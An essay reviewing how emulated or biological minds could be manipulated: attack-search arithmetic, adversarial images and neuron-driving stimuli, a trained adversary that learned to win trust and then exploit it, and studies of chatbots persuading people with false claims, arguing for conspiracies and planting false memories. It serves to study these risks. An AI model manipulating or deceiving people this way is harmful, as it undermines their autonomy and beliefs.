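Feedback could make a much bigger difference. Suppose an attack needs ten steps in the right order, and each guess at a step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. An attacker who guesses all ten at once would need about 10^30 tries. But if he can tell when each step has worked, perhaps because the emulated person stops sounding hostile, he can save a snapshot and start on the next step from there. Each step then takes about 1,000 tries, so he needs only about 10,000 in total, and his 1,000 fast copies get through them in less than a second.

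Whether a mind reveals an attacker's partial progress probably depends on the attack. Trust and sympathy come in degrees that an observer can see, so someone building a false friendship gets plenty of feedback. Someone searching for a single phrase that triggers the behavior they want would get no feedback until they found it.

All of these figures are guesses, and some of the assumptions favour the defender. Christiano's random procedure leaves out malicious strategies, so it would rarely produce a forged letter from the woman's bank, which an ordinary swindler would try first. The person in his example is also careful and well briefed. A lonely emulated man who has never heard of such attacks would presumably be easier to fool. Queries of 30 seconds also leave out slow manipulation. At 1,000 times human speed, a year of friendship takes less than nine hours, and an attacker could try a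 different friendship on each of 1,000 copies in that time.

The arithmetic estimates how quickly an attacker could search, but it also assumes in his favour that there is an attack to find, which may be false. Christiano would be surprised if a search through 10^8 queries turned up an attack on a careful person. If it did, he thinks the person could probably be made more resistant. He suggests having a team look for attacks before relying on anyone's judgment. With emulations, this would mean attacking copies of a person to protect her, and she might reasonably object.

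### Stolen minds and stolen computers

To search this way the attacker needs a copy of the person and a large amount of computing power. He could steal either.

Hanson uses the term "mind theft" for the theft of a copy. He lists torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments among its dangers, though he thinks emulated people would have many ways to prevent it. He also argues that slavery would earn very little in his scenario, because competition pushes wages down to little more than the cost of the hardware. A thief could hire a willing worker for almost the same price as running a stolen copy. If that is right, the thief would have more reason to steal a mind for what it knows, or to practise attacks on it before targeting the original, than to force it to work.

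Some of Hanson's emulated people let anyone copy and run them. A manipulator could practise on one of these public copies and then try what he has learned on another copy of the same original person, even one who keeps her files private.

The computing may not cost much either. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, so faster copies would finish the search sooner at about the same total cost. A search of 10^8 queries would cost about as much as running one person at human speed for 95 years. A company that employs thousands of emulated workers could easily afford that.

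An attacker could avoid paying for computing time by stealing it. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) treat such theft as central to whether emulation could be catastrophic for the world. They conclude that much depends on the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights over processor time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal.

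Eckersley and Sandberg apply the same reasoning to openness. Publishing the technology should make it safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but may be more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. They tentatively favour openness because they see some reasons to think defenders can win. They also think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, while processors are slower, because its effects would be more gradual. Slower processors would also slow down a manipulator. If his 1,000 copies could run only at human speed, the 50-minute search would take about five weeks.

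This argument covers only part of the problem. Good security would stop an attacker from stealing an emulated person's snapshot and would make him pay for his own processors, but he could still write to her or build a surrogate model from her old letters.

### Would human values fail on unusual inputs?

The danger of these searches depends on how common successful attacks are. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety, argues that they may be very common. Machine learning systems often fail on adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause a mistake) and on inputs that differ from their training data, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. Our sense of what is good developed in a narrow range of situations, and outside that range it may give nearly random answers. His possible examples include more powerful versions of video game and social media addiction,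 and moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

Dai also thinks the attacker has the easier job, because an attacker can measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the values he wanted to instil. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. She could refuse all outside contact, but she would lose the conversations that might improve her values.

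Another AI safety researcher replied that the comparison with machine learning is weaker than it looks. People's quick judgments may well be terrible in strange situations, but people can also reason explicitly and notice when a situation is beyond their competence. Explicit reasoning has worked far outside the environment in which humans evolved, while machine learning systems can fail on inputs very close to their training data.

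Dai partly agreed. He thought explicit reasoning might eventually reach the right answer, given enough time and friendly people to talk to, though perhaps only for the few who are especially good at it. Until then it is often wrong, and a persuasive bad argument is an attack on reasoning itself. He agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other, and that people feel confused when the two conflict. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone badly wants a conclusion to be true, or a person can trust one so strongly that it overrides the other. Dai thought this safeguard often works against human manipulators, though he suggested that cults and Nazism may be cases where it failed. He doubted that it would survive a much more powerful search.

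Christiano also asked what the comparison adds, since everyone agrees that some inputs make people behave badly. Dai answered that it had changed his view. He used to think of human failures as something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases. He now suspects that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, with bad behaviour all around it. If he is right, an attacker may need far fewer than 10^30 tries, because a small change in almost any direction could take a person out of the safe region.

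The reply about explicit reasoning seems strong for biological people, who have adapted to much that evolution did not prepare them for. That would be surprising if their safe region were very small, although very little of what they adapted to came from someone searching for a way to break them.

Dai's hopeful case is less reassuring for an emulated woman whose host is the attacker, because it depends on having time to think and friends to talk to, and the host controls both. He can demand an answer within a minute and impersonate her friends.

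## Experiments with images and sentences computed to mislead people or drive neurons

Wei Dai compared human values to machine learning systems, which an attacker can fool with a well-chosen change to their input. For example, a network that recognises a school bus may call it an ostrich after a change to the photo that a person would hardly notice. Researchers have now tested such images on more than a thousand people, after long assuming that people were immune to them. Other teams have used models of brains to design pictures and sentences that excite chosen parts of a living brain. These experiments show what happens when somebody searches systematically for inputs that a brain handles badly, but they test only a small part of Dai's idea, because mistaking a dog for a bird is very different from adopting a stranger's values.

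### How to compute an adversarial image

Suppose an attacker wants an image-recognition network to label a photo of a dog "bird". The network takes the red, green and blue values of every pixel and calculates a probability for each label. Making one pixel slightly redder changes the probability of "bird" by a tiny amount. Because the attacker knows all the arithmetic inside the network, he can calculate this effect for every pixel value at once. The list of these effects is called the gradient. He changes every pixel slightly in the direction that makes "bird" more likely, calculates the gradient again for the altered photo, and repeats. Each effect is tiny, but a small photo has about 150,000 pixel values, and the effects add up.

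He also sets a limit on the total change, and shrinks the change back whenever it gets too big. One round looks like this:

δ_new = Proj_ε( δ − η ∇L(x + δ) )

Here x is the original photo and δ is the change so far. L measures how far the network is from answering "bird", ∇L is its gradient, and η is the size of each nudge. Proj_ε shrinks the result to fit within the limit ε. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used between 200 and 2,000 rounds in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), and could make 100 images in five minutes on one graphics processor.

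Papers measure ε in two ways, so their numbers are hard to compare. Some limit the change to each pixel, so ε = 2 means that no colour value may change by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. Others limit the total change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, with each value scaled from 0 to 1. For a photo 224 pixels square, turning one black pixel white is a total change of 1.73, and two unrelated photos typically differ by about 130. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, calculate that a per-pixel limit of 32 is equivalent to a total limit of 48.7.

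An attacker can't use this method on a living person, because nobody has the equations for her brain. He has to compute the image using a network and hope that it also works on her. There was some reason to expect that it might, because images that fool one network often fool others, even ones with a different design.

### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, computed images that fooled ten networks, on the theory that these would be more likely to fool another system too. They could change each pixel's value by up to 32, which is large enough to notice. They also gave each network an extra layer that blurred the edges of the picture, as the human eye does. Then they showed each image to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black and white patterns, and asked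 whether they had seen, for example, a cat or a dog.

People made more mistakes on these images than on the originals. To check whether the changes had simply spoiled the picture, the team also turned each pattern upside down before adding it to the photo. An upside-down pattern does about as much damage but doesn't line up with the animal. Most people did worse with the pattern the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), by an overlapping team, describes an experiment with the same design and number of people, and puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

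A better check gave people only two answers to choose from, both wrong. For example, they might glimpse an aeroplane and have to call it a cat or a dog. If the computer had altered the picture towards "dog", they chose "dog" more than half the time. Making the aeroplane harder to recognise would not by itself explain why they preferred "dog" to "cat".

People generally weren't fooled when they had unlimited time. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. The brain has many connections that carry signals backwards and sideways, which these networks lack, and a longer look may give those connections time to correct the mistake. Or people may be just as vulnerable after a longer look, but to different images, which no one can find using a network without such connections. An emulated mind would have all these connections, so an attacker with a copy could use it to find those images if they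 exist.

### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller, with per-pixel limits from 2 to 16. They ran three experiments with about 390 people each. In one, people saw two copies of the same photo, perhaps of an omelette, side by side. The computer had altered one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and people had to decide which omelette looked more like a cat.

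People's choices matched the computer's slightly more often than chance. At the smallest change, they picked the "cat" omelette on 52 percent of trials, while a network that wasn't used to make the images picked it on 85 percent. The effect on people grew with the size of the change and appeared for every category the team tried. In alternate blocks of trials, people had to pick the more truck-like picture instead. Their choices shifted accordingly, so they weren't just choosing whichever copy looked more distorted.

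The bias is reliable but very weak, and the altered omelette still looked like an omelette. People made relatively few errors when the team asked them to classify altered images one at a time, even at a limit of 16. A forced choice between two near-identical pictures is designed to bring out preferences that would otherwise never affect an answer.

Veerabadran and colleagues worry that somebody could use a weak effect on a very large number of people, for instance to make a politician's photo look more trustworthy. They didn't test this, and say it is unclear whether the method works for anything other than physical categories like cats and trucks.

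### Larger shifts

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo got much bigger effects by starting from robustly trained networks. During training, these networks are repeatedly attacked with altered images and learn to keep giving the right answer. They still make mistakes, but it takes a larger change to the image to cause them, and the change tends to look like something recognizable. A pattern that makes an ordinary network mistake a dog for a bird looks like static, whereas one that works on a robustly trained network may contain hints of feathers or a beak.

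A group of 119 people saw such images for 200 milliseconds each and chose from nine animals, including the right one. With a total budget of 30, about 90 percent of answers no longer matched the original animal. When an image was altered to make people see a particular animal, they chose it about 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Images made with an ordinary network and the same budget barely affected anyone. Results changed little between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the effect doesn't depend on an unnaturally short glimpse.

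| Experiment | People | Viewing time | Change, as a total budget | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 38 | 63–71 ms | up to about 49 | more errors than with the same pattern upside down |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | about 390 in each of three experiments | no limit | up to about 3 at the smallest, 24 at the largest | 52% followed the smallest change (chance 50%) |
| Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo | 119 | 200 ms | 30 | 60% named the target (chance 11%) |

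(The first two budgets are conversions from per-pixel limits, for a photo 224 pixels square.)

However, Guo and colleagues point out that anyone with a budget above 20 can fool people by pasting a small object into the picture, without any model of vision. The budget here was 30, so some of the 119 people may have correctly reported a bird that the computer had, in effect, drawn on top of the dog. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that blending photos of the target animal into the original with the same budget had no effect, but a faint blend over the whole picture is a weaker comparison than a small, sharp bird in the corner. Their results at smaller budgets are better evidence, because the best network's images began to produce a measurable shift towards the target at a budget of about 9, where pasting would be much harder.

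### Choosing an answer and seeing something else

All these experiments had people choose from a list of answers, which affects what their choices show about what they saw. People can say which omelette is more like a cat without seeing a cat. But if someone sees a picture for 200 milliseconds and picks "bird" when "dog" is also on the list, she has probably seen something different, although she might describe it in her own words as a dog with strange fur.

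The same problem caused a dispute over a stranger set of images, including patches of television static that networks confidently label as objects. Zhou and Firestone (*Humans can decipher adversarial images*, 2019) found that people could predict which label a machine would give them. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, 2020) replied that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between images. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell almost to chance. People seemed to be making educated guesses from features such as colour, and a person can guess that a computer would call an orange blob a basketball without believing that it is one.

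Asking people to describe freely what they see would show how much their perception changes. This matters for protecting an emulated mind because an attacker who wants an emulated woman to believe that a door is open needs her to see an open door. A picture that she would only call slightly more door-like when forced to choose wouldn't help him.

### Fitting a model to a brain

Researchers trained the networks in these experiments on labelled photos, without recording from the brains they were trying to fool. Other researchers show an animal many pictures, record how its neurons respond, and fit a model that predicts the responses. They then use the model to compute new pictures that should have a chosen effect on the neurons, and test them on the same animal. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* calls this a closed-loop experiment.

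An influential example is *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019), by Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo. The team recorded from V4, an area midway along the part of the visual system that recognises objects. According to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, three macaques looked at 640 grey pictures of objects such as cars, chairs and faces on random backgrounds. The team fitted a formula that predicted each recording site's firing from activity inside an existing image-recognition network. They could then use the gradient method to compute pictures that should produce a high firing rate, much as an attacker would use it to produce a wrong label. The resulting abstract patterns made neurons fire faster than natural pictures did. The team also tried to excite one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, and partly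 succeeded.

In the same year Edgar Walker and colleagues ran a similar loop on mice. They recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and computed the picture that would most excite individual neurons. These pictures excited the neurons more than the control pictures did. They also had more complicated shapes than the simple striped patches that neuroscientists had generally thought these neurons respond to best.

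Altering pictures at random doesn't produce these results. In a later experiment, described in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, the team computed the picture that should excite a neuron most, then a set of different-looking pictures that should excite it almost as much. For comparison, they also altered the first picture in random directions. Although these changes were smaller, the resulting pictures produced only 55 percent as much activity as the computed set. A brain can tolerate one change and react strongly to another of the same size, and an attacker needs a model to distinguish the two.

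Fitting a separate model to every animal takes a lot of recording. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained one model on recordings from several mice watching videos. With a little extra data from a new mouse, the model could predict that mouse's responses. It also predicted responses to moving dots and noise patterns, which were not in its training data. If human brains are similar enough for this to work, an attacker could learn most of what he needs from volunteers and use only a short recording of the target.

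Some experimenters find images that drive a neuron without using a model of it. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, an image generator produces a batch of pictures, a monkey looks at each for 100 milliseconds, and a program uses the firing rates of one of the monkey's neurons to choose the next batch. After enough rounds, the program arrives at pictures that the neuron responds to strongly. Someone with a snapshot of an emulated mind could run the same search with access to every neuron, and wouldn't have to wait for a live animal to look at each picture.

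### Hidden changes to ordinary scenes

Abstract patterns would make an emulated woman suspicious, but changes can also be hidden in ordinary photos, as in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025). The team recorded from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the object-recognition system, in three macaques. On the first day, a monkey saw at least 10,000 photos, twice each. Overnight, the team fitted a robustly trained network to about ten recording sites and computed changes to new photos that would raise the activity of chosen sites and leave the others unchanged. The monkey saw these photos the next day.

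Nearly invisible changes to the photos had large effects. One site normally fired between 54 and 294 times per second, depending on the photo, but averaged 514 when the team targeted it. Neighbouring sites changed much less, and across the experiments the intended effect was 2.6 times the size of the side effects. The team also used altered photos to produce a pattern of activity that spelled out the letters MIT when plotted.

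The main practical obstacle is that each change works only on the photo it was made for. The model predicted that no single overlay would have the intended effect on every picture. To affect someone looking around a room, an attacker would have to compute a new change within a fraction of a second of each eye movement. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues suggest that fast augmented-reality glasses might one day make this possible. A host wouldn't need that speed, because it could pause the emulated woman after each eye movement, spend an hour computing the next image, and resume her without her noticing the gap.

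The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a dot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the photos looked any different to them. The team controlled about ten sites in a region of roughly 10 million neurons, and they say their results may not hold for larger populations of neurons.

### Sensitive neurons and stable perception

Guo and colleagues measured how far a small change to a picture can move one site in IT. They define sensitivity as

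s(ε) = average over photos x of [ max |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ

where r is the site's firing rate, δ is any change within the total budget ε, and σ is how much the site's firing normally varies between photos. To look for the worst possible change, they recorded from 21 sites for six days, refitting their model after each session and using it to compute stronger attacks. Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of their smallest changes grew 2.7-fold.

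The neurons were about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than those of robustly trained networks. They may be more sensitive than measured, since the team had only an approximate model of them. One site hardly responded to dogs, but with a budget of about 2.5, not much more than it takes to turn one black pixel white, the team could make it respond to a dog as strongly as it did to its preferred kind of object. At a budget of 10, sites fired 310 times per second on average, compared with 216 for their preferred objects.

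People can barely see changes of this size, if at all. Guo and colleagues showed 50 people two pictures in quick succession and asked whether they were identical. At a budget of 1, people were right 51 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Yet even that budget measurably affected the monkeys' neurons.

The world looks stable to us even though the neurons that recognise objects are easy to disturb. Guo and colleagues suggest that perception may be less stable than we think, and that nobody had searched for the images that would show this. The 2023 experiment on people partly supports this explanation, but a large gap remains. A budget of 2.5 could reverse a neuron's preferences, while people's answers only began to shift at about 9.

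They suggest instead that the brain corrects errors by combining many neurons. If a million neurons respond as they would to a dog, it hardly matters that one responds as it would to a car. To fool the whole population, an attacker has to push many neurons in a consistent direction, which may require a change big enough to see. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues make a suggestion that fits with this: many different states of IT correspond to the same experience. A computed image could then change the neurons' activity a lot without changing what the viewer sees. They add that IT sends signals to regions such as the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, and speculate that a hidden change might affect those regions while the picture looks normal. If so, the fact that a picture looks normal would be poor evidence that the viewer is safe.

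Noise might also help. A biological neuron responds a little differently each time it receives the same input. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that adding this kind of randomness to artificial networks makes both vision and hearing models harder to fool, but somewhat less accurate on normal inputs. This protection would be fragile in an emulated mind. Computers usually generate randomness from a starting number called a seed, so a host that reused the seed would get exactly the same noise every time and could optimise an image against the noise the emulated woman was about to experience.

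### Sentences and pictures in the human scanner

Researchers rarely have electrodes in healthy people's brains, so most human experiments use functional MRI, which detects changes in blood flow. Its measurements average over many neurons and several seconds. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) reports a test with two people. The team computed pictures to activate each of five visual regions. Four of the regions responded more to their own pictures than to those meant for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and in one region for the other.

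Greta Tuckute and colleagues did something similar with language in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024). They scanned people reading 1,000 varied sentences and fitted a model, based on a GPT language model, that predicted how strongly each sentence would activate the brain's language areas. They then used it to select new sentences that should produce an especially strong or weak response, and these had the predicted effects when new people read them in the scanner. The response depended heavily on how surprising and how well-formed a sentence was, so a strong response seems to reflect the effort of making sense of unusual wording. This is of little use to an attacker, who would gain far more from a plain sentence like "your son is in hospital" than from an odd one that strongly activated the language areas.

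The amygdala, a part of the brain that deals with emotion, looks like a more worrying target. Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroVolve*, computed pictures to raise or lower its activity. They averaged models of eight people who had each seen thousands of photos in a scanner. Starting from photos that should have had no effect on the amygdala, they generated 65 pictures meant to excite it and 65 meant to quieten it. Six new people then viewed these pictures in the scanner, along with the natural photos that the model ranked highest and lowest.

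The pictures designed to increase the brain response did so in the new people. Those designed to reduce it lowered the average response, but not by a statistically significant amount. Neither set did better than the best natural photos. When the program tried to excite the amygdala, it mostly produced faces with strong expressions, open mouths and visible teeth, which neuroscientists already knew to be effective. Anyone could get the same result by searching a photo library for people laughing.

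Chen and colleagues also computed pictures for individual people. For a brain area that responds to faces, one person's pictures emphasised young children, and another's emphasised groups of adults. In at least some areas, the natural photos that each person's brain model ranked highest differed in the same way. The team tested these personal pictures only on a second model, but in their earlier work, pictures tailored to one person produced stronger responses in some of that person's visual areas than pictures made for other people.

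The largest model of this kind is TRIBE v2, which d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues describe in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026). They trained it on over 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people to predict activity across the cortex in response to video, sound and language, and used it to repeat classic experiments in simulation. It could in principle guide a search for manipulative films, but only crudely. By default it predicts the response of an average person, according to *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026). It also averages visual features across the picture, so *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) started from the hypothesis that it would not distinguish something on the left from something on the right. If so, it would be very poor at choosing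 individual pixels.

### What an exact copy would change

Better models have repeatedly produced stronger attacks. In the 2023 experiment, attacks computed with ordinary networks barely affected the people tested, while those computed with robustly trained networks affected most of them. Veerabadran and colleagues compared two types of network and found that people clearly preferred the images from the type that relies more on shape, as human vision does. Guo and colleagues' attacks got stronger with every extra day of recording. An attacker with an exact copy of an emulated mind would have the best possible model of it and wouldn't have to fit one to data.

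Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues estimated how much less precise an attack becomes when it relies on a model fitted to the target's responses. They replaced the monkey with a simulated one, made from units of their own network, and tried to attack it using a model fitted to its responses. Even with a huge number of training images, the ratio of intended effects to side effects was a fifth of what the model predicted. An attacker with a copy of the target would avoid this loss completely, because they would not need to fit a model.

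The attacker would still need to find the gradient. The calculation used for artificial networks may not work on brain emulations, because a neuron either fires or doesn't, and a tiny change in its input often makes no difference. He could instead change each pixel value separately and measure the effect. A small photo has 150,528 pixel values, so at 200 milliseconds each, one round would take over eight hours at human speed. With 1,000 copies running 1,000 times as fast, a round would take 0.03 seconds, and 2,000 rounds would take about a minute. Neural noise would hide the effect of changing a single value, but a host that reuses the same random seed for every run could measure it exactly.

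The 2023 experiment used adversarial images made with an artificial network, not with the participants' own brains, and the images still worked. Some weaknesses of human vision are evidently common to most people, so differences between brains may protect people less than hoped. An attacker could start with images that work on nearly everyone and use the copy to improve them.

But the attacker would get only the effect he optimises for. Nobody has identified a pattern of activity that means "trusts the host", and raising activity in the amygdala or a face area doesn't make a person obey. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), researchers used a model to choose where to stimulate the visual cortex electrically, and the stimulation shifted the animals' judgements about what was on a screen. The study doesn't show whether even direct stimulation could change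 a goal or a loyalty. The attacker could avoid this problem by scoring images on what the copy does, such as whether she agrees to a request, but no experiment has tried this with anything more important than naming an animal.

It's also unclear how strongly a picture can affect a brain, even if it's computed with a very good model. Computed images drove single monkey neurons well past their natural limits, but for the human amygdala they only matched a good photo of a face. Chen and colleagues think models fitted to one person might do better, in which case an exact copy of that person would be a serious threat. It's also possible that large groups of neurons are hard to push outside their usual range with anything a person sees. In that case, even an attacker with a perfect copy of an emulated person would find no image more effective than an ordinary photo, such as one of someone they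 love.

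## Experiments on steering choices and beliefs

An attacker can judge each attempt by what the person does next, without knowing which neurons to excite. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built an automatic attacker that works this way and tested it on about 660 people playing simple games. In larger experiments since then, researchers have measured how well chatbots change political opinions, and in a few smaller ones they have planted false memories. These studies mostly report averages over many people, but someone attacking an emulated person cares only about the effect on that person.

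### Training an attacker on imitation people

Dezfouli and colleagues first built an imitation of a human player. They recorded people playing a game and fitted a recurrent neural network, a program that keeps a running summary of everything so far and uses it to predict the next choice. Training adjusted the network's settings, Θ, to make this number as small as possible:

L(Θ) = − Σ_n Σ_t log π_t^n(a_t^n)

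Here a_t^n is the choice that player n made in round t, and π_t^n(a_t^n) is the probability the network gave that choice. L gets smaller as the network predicts people's choices better.

The team then froze the imitation and trained a second program, the adversary, to manipulate it. The adversary controlled part of the game, such as when to pay out rewards, and scored whenever the imitation behaved as intended. It learned by trial and error, in up to a million training steps. The team could in principle have trained it directly on people, but people respond too slowly and it needed too many tries. An attacker who could copy and rewind an emulated person would avoid both problems.

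Finally, the adversary played against real people. In two of the three games, the imitation received the player's actual choices during play, and the adversary used the imitation's running summary to plan its next move.

In one game, people chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent whenever the chosen square held a reward. The adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so neither was better overall, but it could time them to make people prefer one particular square. The 157 players chose that square 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent that would be expected with no influence. The model imitating human players, trained on 484 other people, chose it 76.4 percent of the time, so the attack was somewhat less effective on real players.

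The adversary's main strategy was to waste the other square's rewards. It placed rewards on the target square until the player settled there, then put rewards on the other square while the player wasn't choosing it. Some players tended to try the other square once and go straight back if they found no reward. For them, the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after they left it.

These tactics depended on training the adversary against the right model. An adversary trained against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, made that algorithm choose the target 73 percent of the time, but made the model that imitated people choose it only 58 percent of the time.

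The game came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein launched in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019) to find out whether psychological principles or mathematical models are better at influencing choices. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe the winning entry, which they designed by hand. They guessed that people like regularity, so their algorithm paid rewards on the target square in a simple pattern and stopped the pattern whenever a player tried the other square. Players chose the target 69.8 percent of the time. Different people played against the two programs, so we can't tell which was better, but the trained adversary evidently had no great advantage over the hand-designed algorithm. Following the pattern also cost people money. Players who split their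 choices almost evenly earned 28 cents on average, and the rest earned 24.6.

In another of Dezfouli's games, people had to press the space bar for a common symbol and not press it for a rare one. The adversary could choose only the order of the 350 symbols, and couldn't see how anyone responded. It put more of the rare symbols near the end, when people were more prone to mistakes. The 139 players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

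In each of the remaining game's ten rounds, the player received 20 units of money and could hand any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the trustee decided how much to give back. An adversary trained to make as much money as possible repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply later, and returned nothing in the last round. It learned to win people's trust and then abuse it without being programmed to do so, and it earned significantly more from 209 people than a trustee that repaid at random. The team also trained an adversary to equalise earnings, and it narrowed the earnings gap between the two players, so the same method can also benefit people.

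### Changing political opinions

People rarely care which of two squares they click, but they have reasons for their political opinions and may defend them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each talk with one of 19 language models, in conversations covering 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, opinions moved 9.4 points further when a model tried to persuade people than when none did.

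Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a single 200-word written message. The most effective instruction was to give people plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the team told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values moved opinion less than the instruction to be persuasive did. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point, even when the model knew the person's initial opinion, the reasons for it and nine facts such as age and political party.

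The team also tested a small search over possible replies. They trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. *Artificial Influence* (2023) compares this method to hiring a team of speechwriters and picking the best speech. The search added 2.3 points for openly available models and about 0.6 for commercial ones. A small model that can run on a laptop went from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. The scoring model is a surrogate model in the sense used earlier, but it represents listeners in general rather than one person.

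*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders, including debaters and fundraisers, most of whom competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The fundraisers had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations, and the team didn't tell them whether their partner was human.

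| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

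The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the team limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very well. Other minds could have this advantage too. A debater emulated at 1,000 times human speed would write a 54-word reply in about a tenth of a second.

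False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. Costello and colleagues tested deliberate misinformation in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). Participants named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and a model was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The models could talk people into such theories. The researchers had a model correct its false claims afterward.

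AI also changed what people did with small amounts of real money. People who talked with an AI gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did, while those who talked with a professional fundraiser gave 7 pence more.

Most of these effects faded. In the 2025 experiments, about 40 percent of one model's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people again, five to ten months after their political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. They could no longer detect any effect on donations either. Fading would hinder an attacker who wants an emulated woman's lasting loyalty but can't keep talking to her, though it would not protect her from one who only needs her signature that day.

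### Planting false memories

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Some of them then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading, from a chatbot that introduced itself as a police interviewer. One misleading question was about a security camera in front of the shop "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. If someone said yes, the chatbot praised the answer and added details about the car. Other participants answered the same questions on a form or from a chatbot that gave no feedback, and a control group answered none.

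People who had talked with the encouraging chatbot misremembered an average of 1.82 of the five details, compared with 1.34 for the other chatbot, 1.08 for the form and 0.54 for the control group. The encouraging chatbot had therefore planted 36 percent of the false details. The paper sometimes says instead that the chatbot misled 36 percent of the people, which doesn't follow. A week later, the encouraging chatbot's group still misremembered 1.84 details, but the control group's average had risen to 1.02, so the gap had shrunk from 1.28 details to 0.82.

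In a follow-up study, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2025), 180 people read an article, and some then discussed it with a chatbot that mixed in false details. These discussions produced more false memories than reading a misleading summary. However, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the people who talked to the chatbot were also the least confident in their memories. The robbery chatbot had made people more confident in their false memories, so it is unclear whether doubt would warn an emulated person that someone had misled them.

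It is probably much harder to make people remember an entire event that never happened. In a well-known experiment, researchers tried to convince people that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children. A 2023 replication reported success with 35 percent of participants. But according to Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought*, a later analysis of the same data found no one with a completely false memory. Many participants had described real events or expressed serious doubts about the invented details.

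### What an average hides

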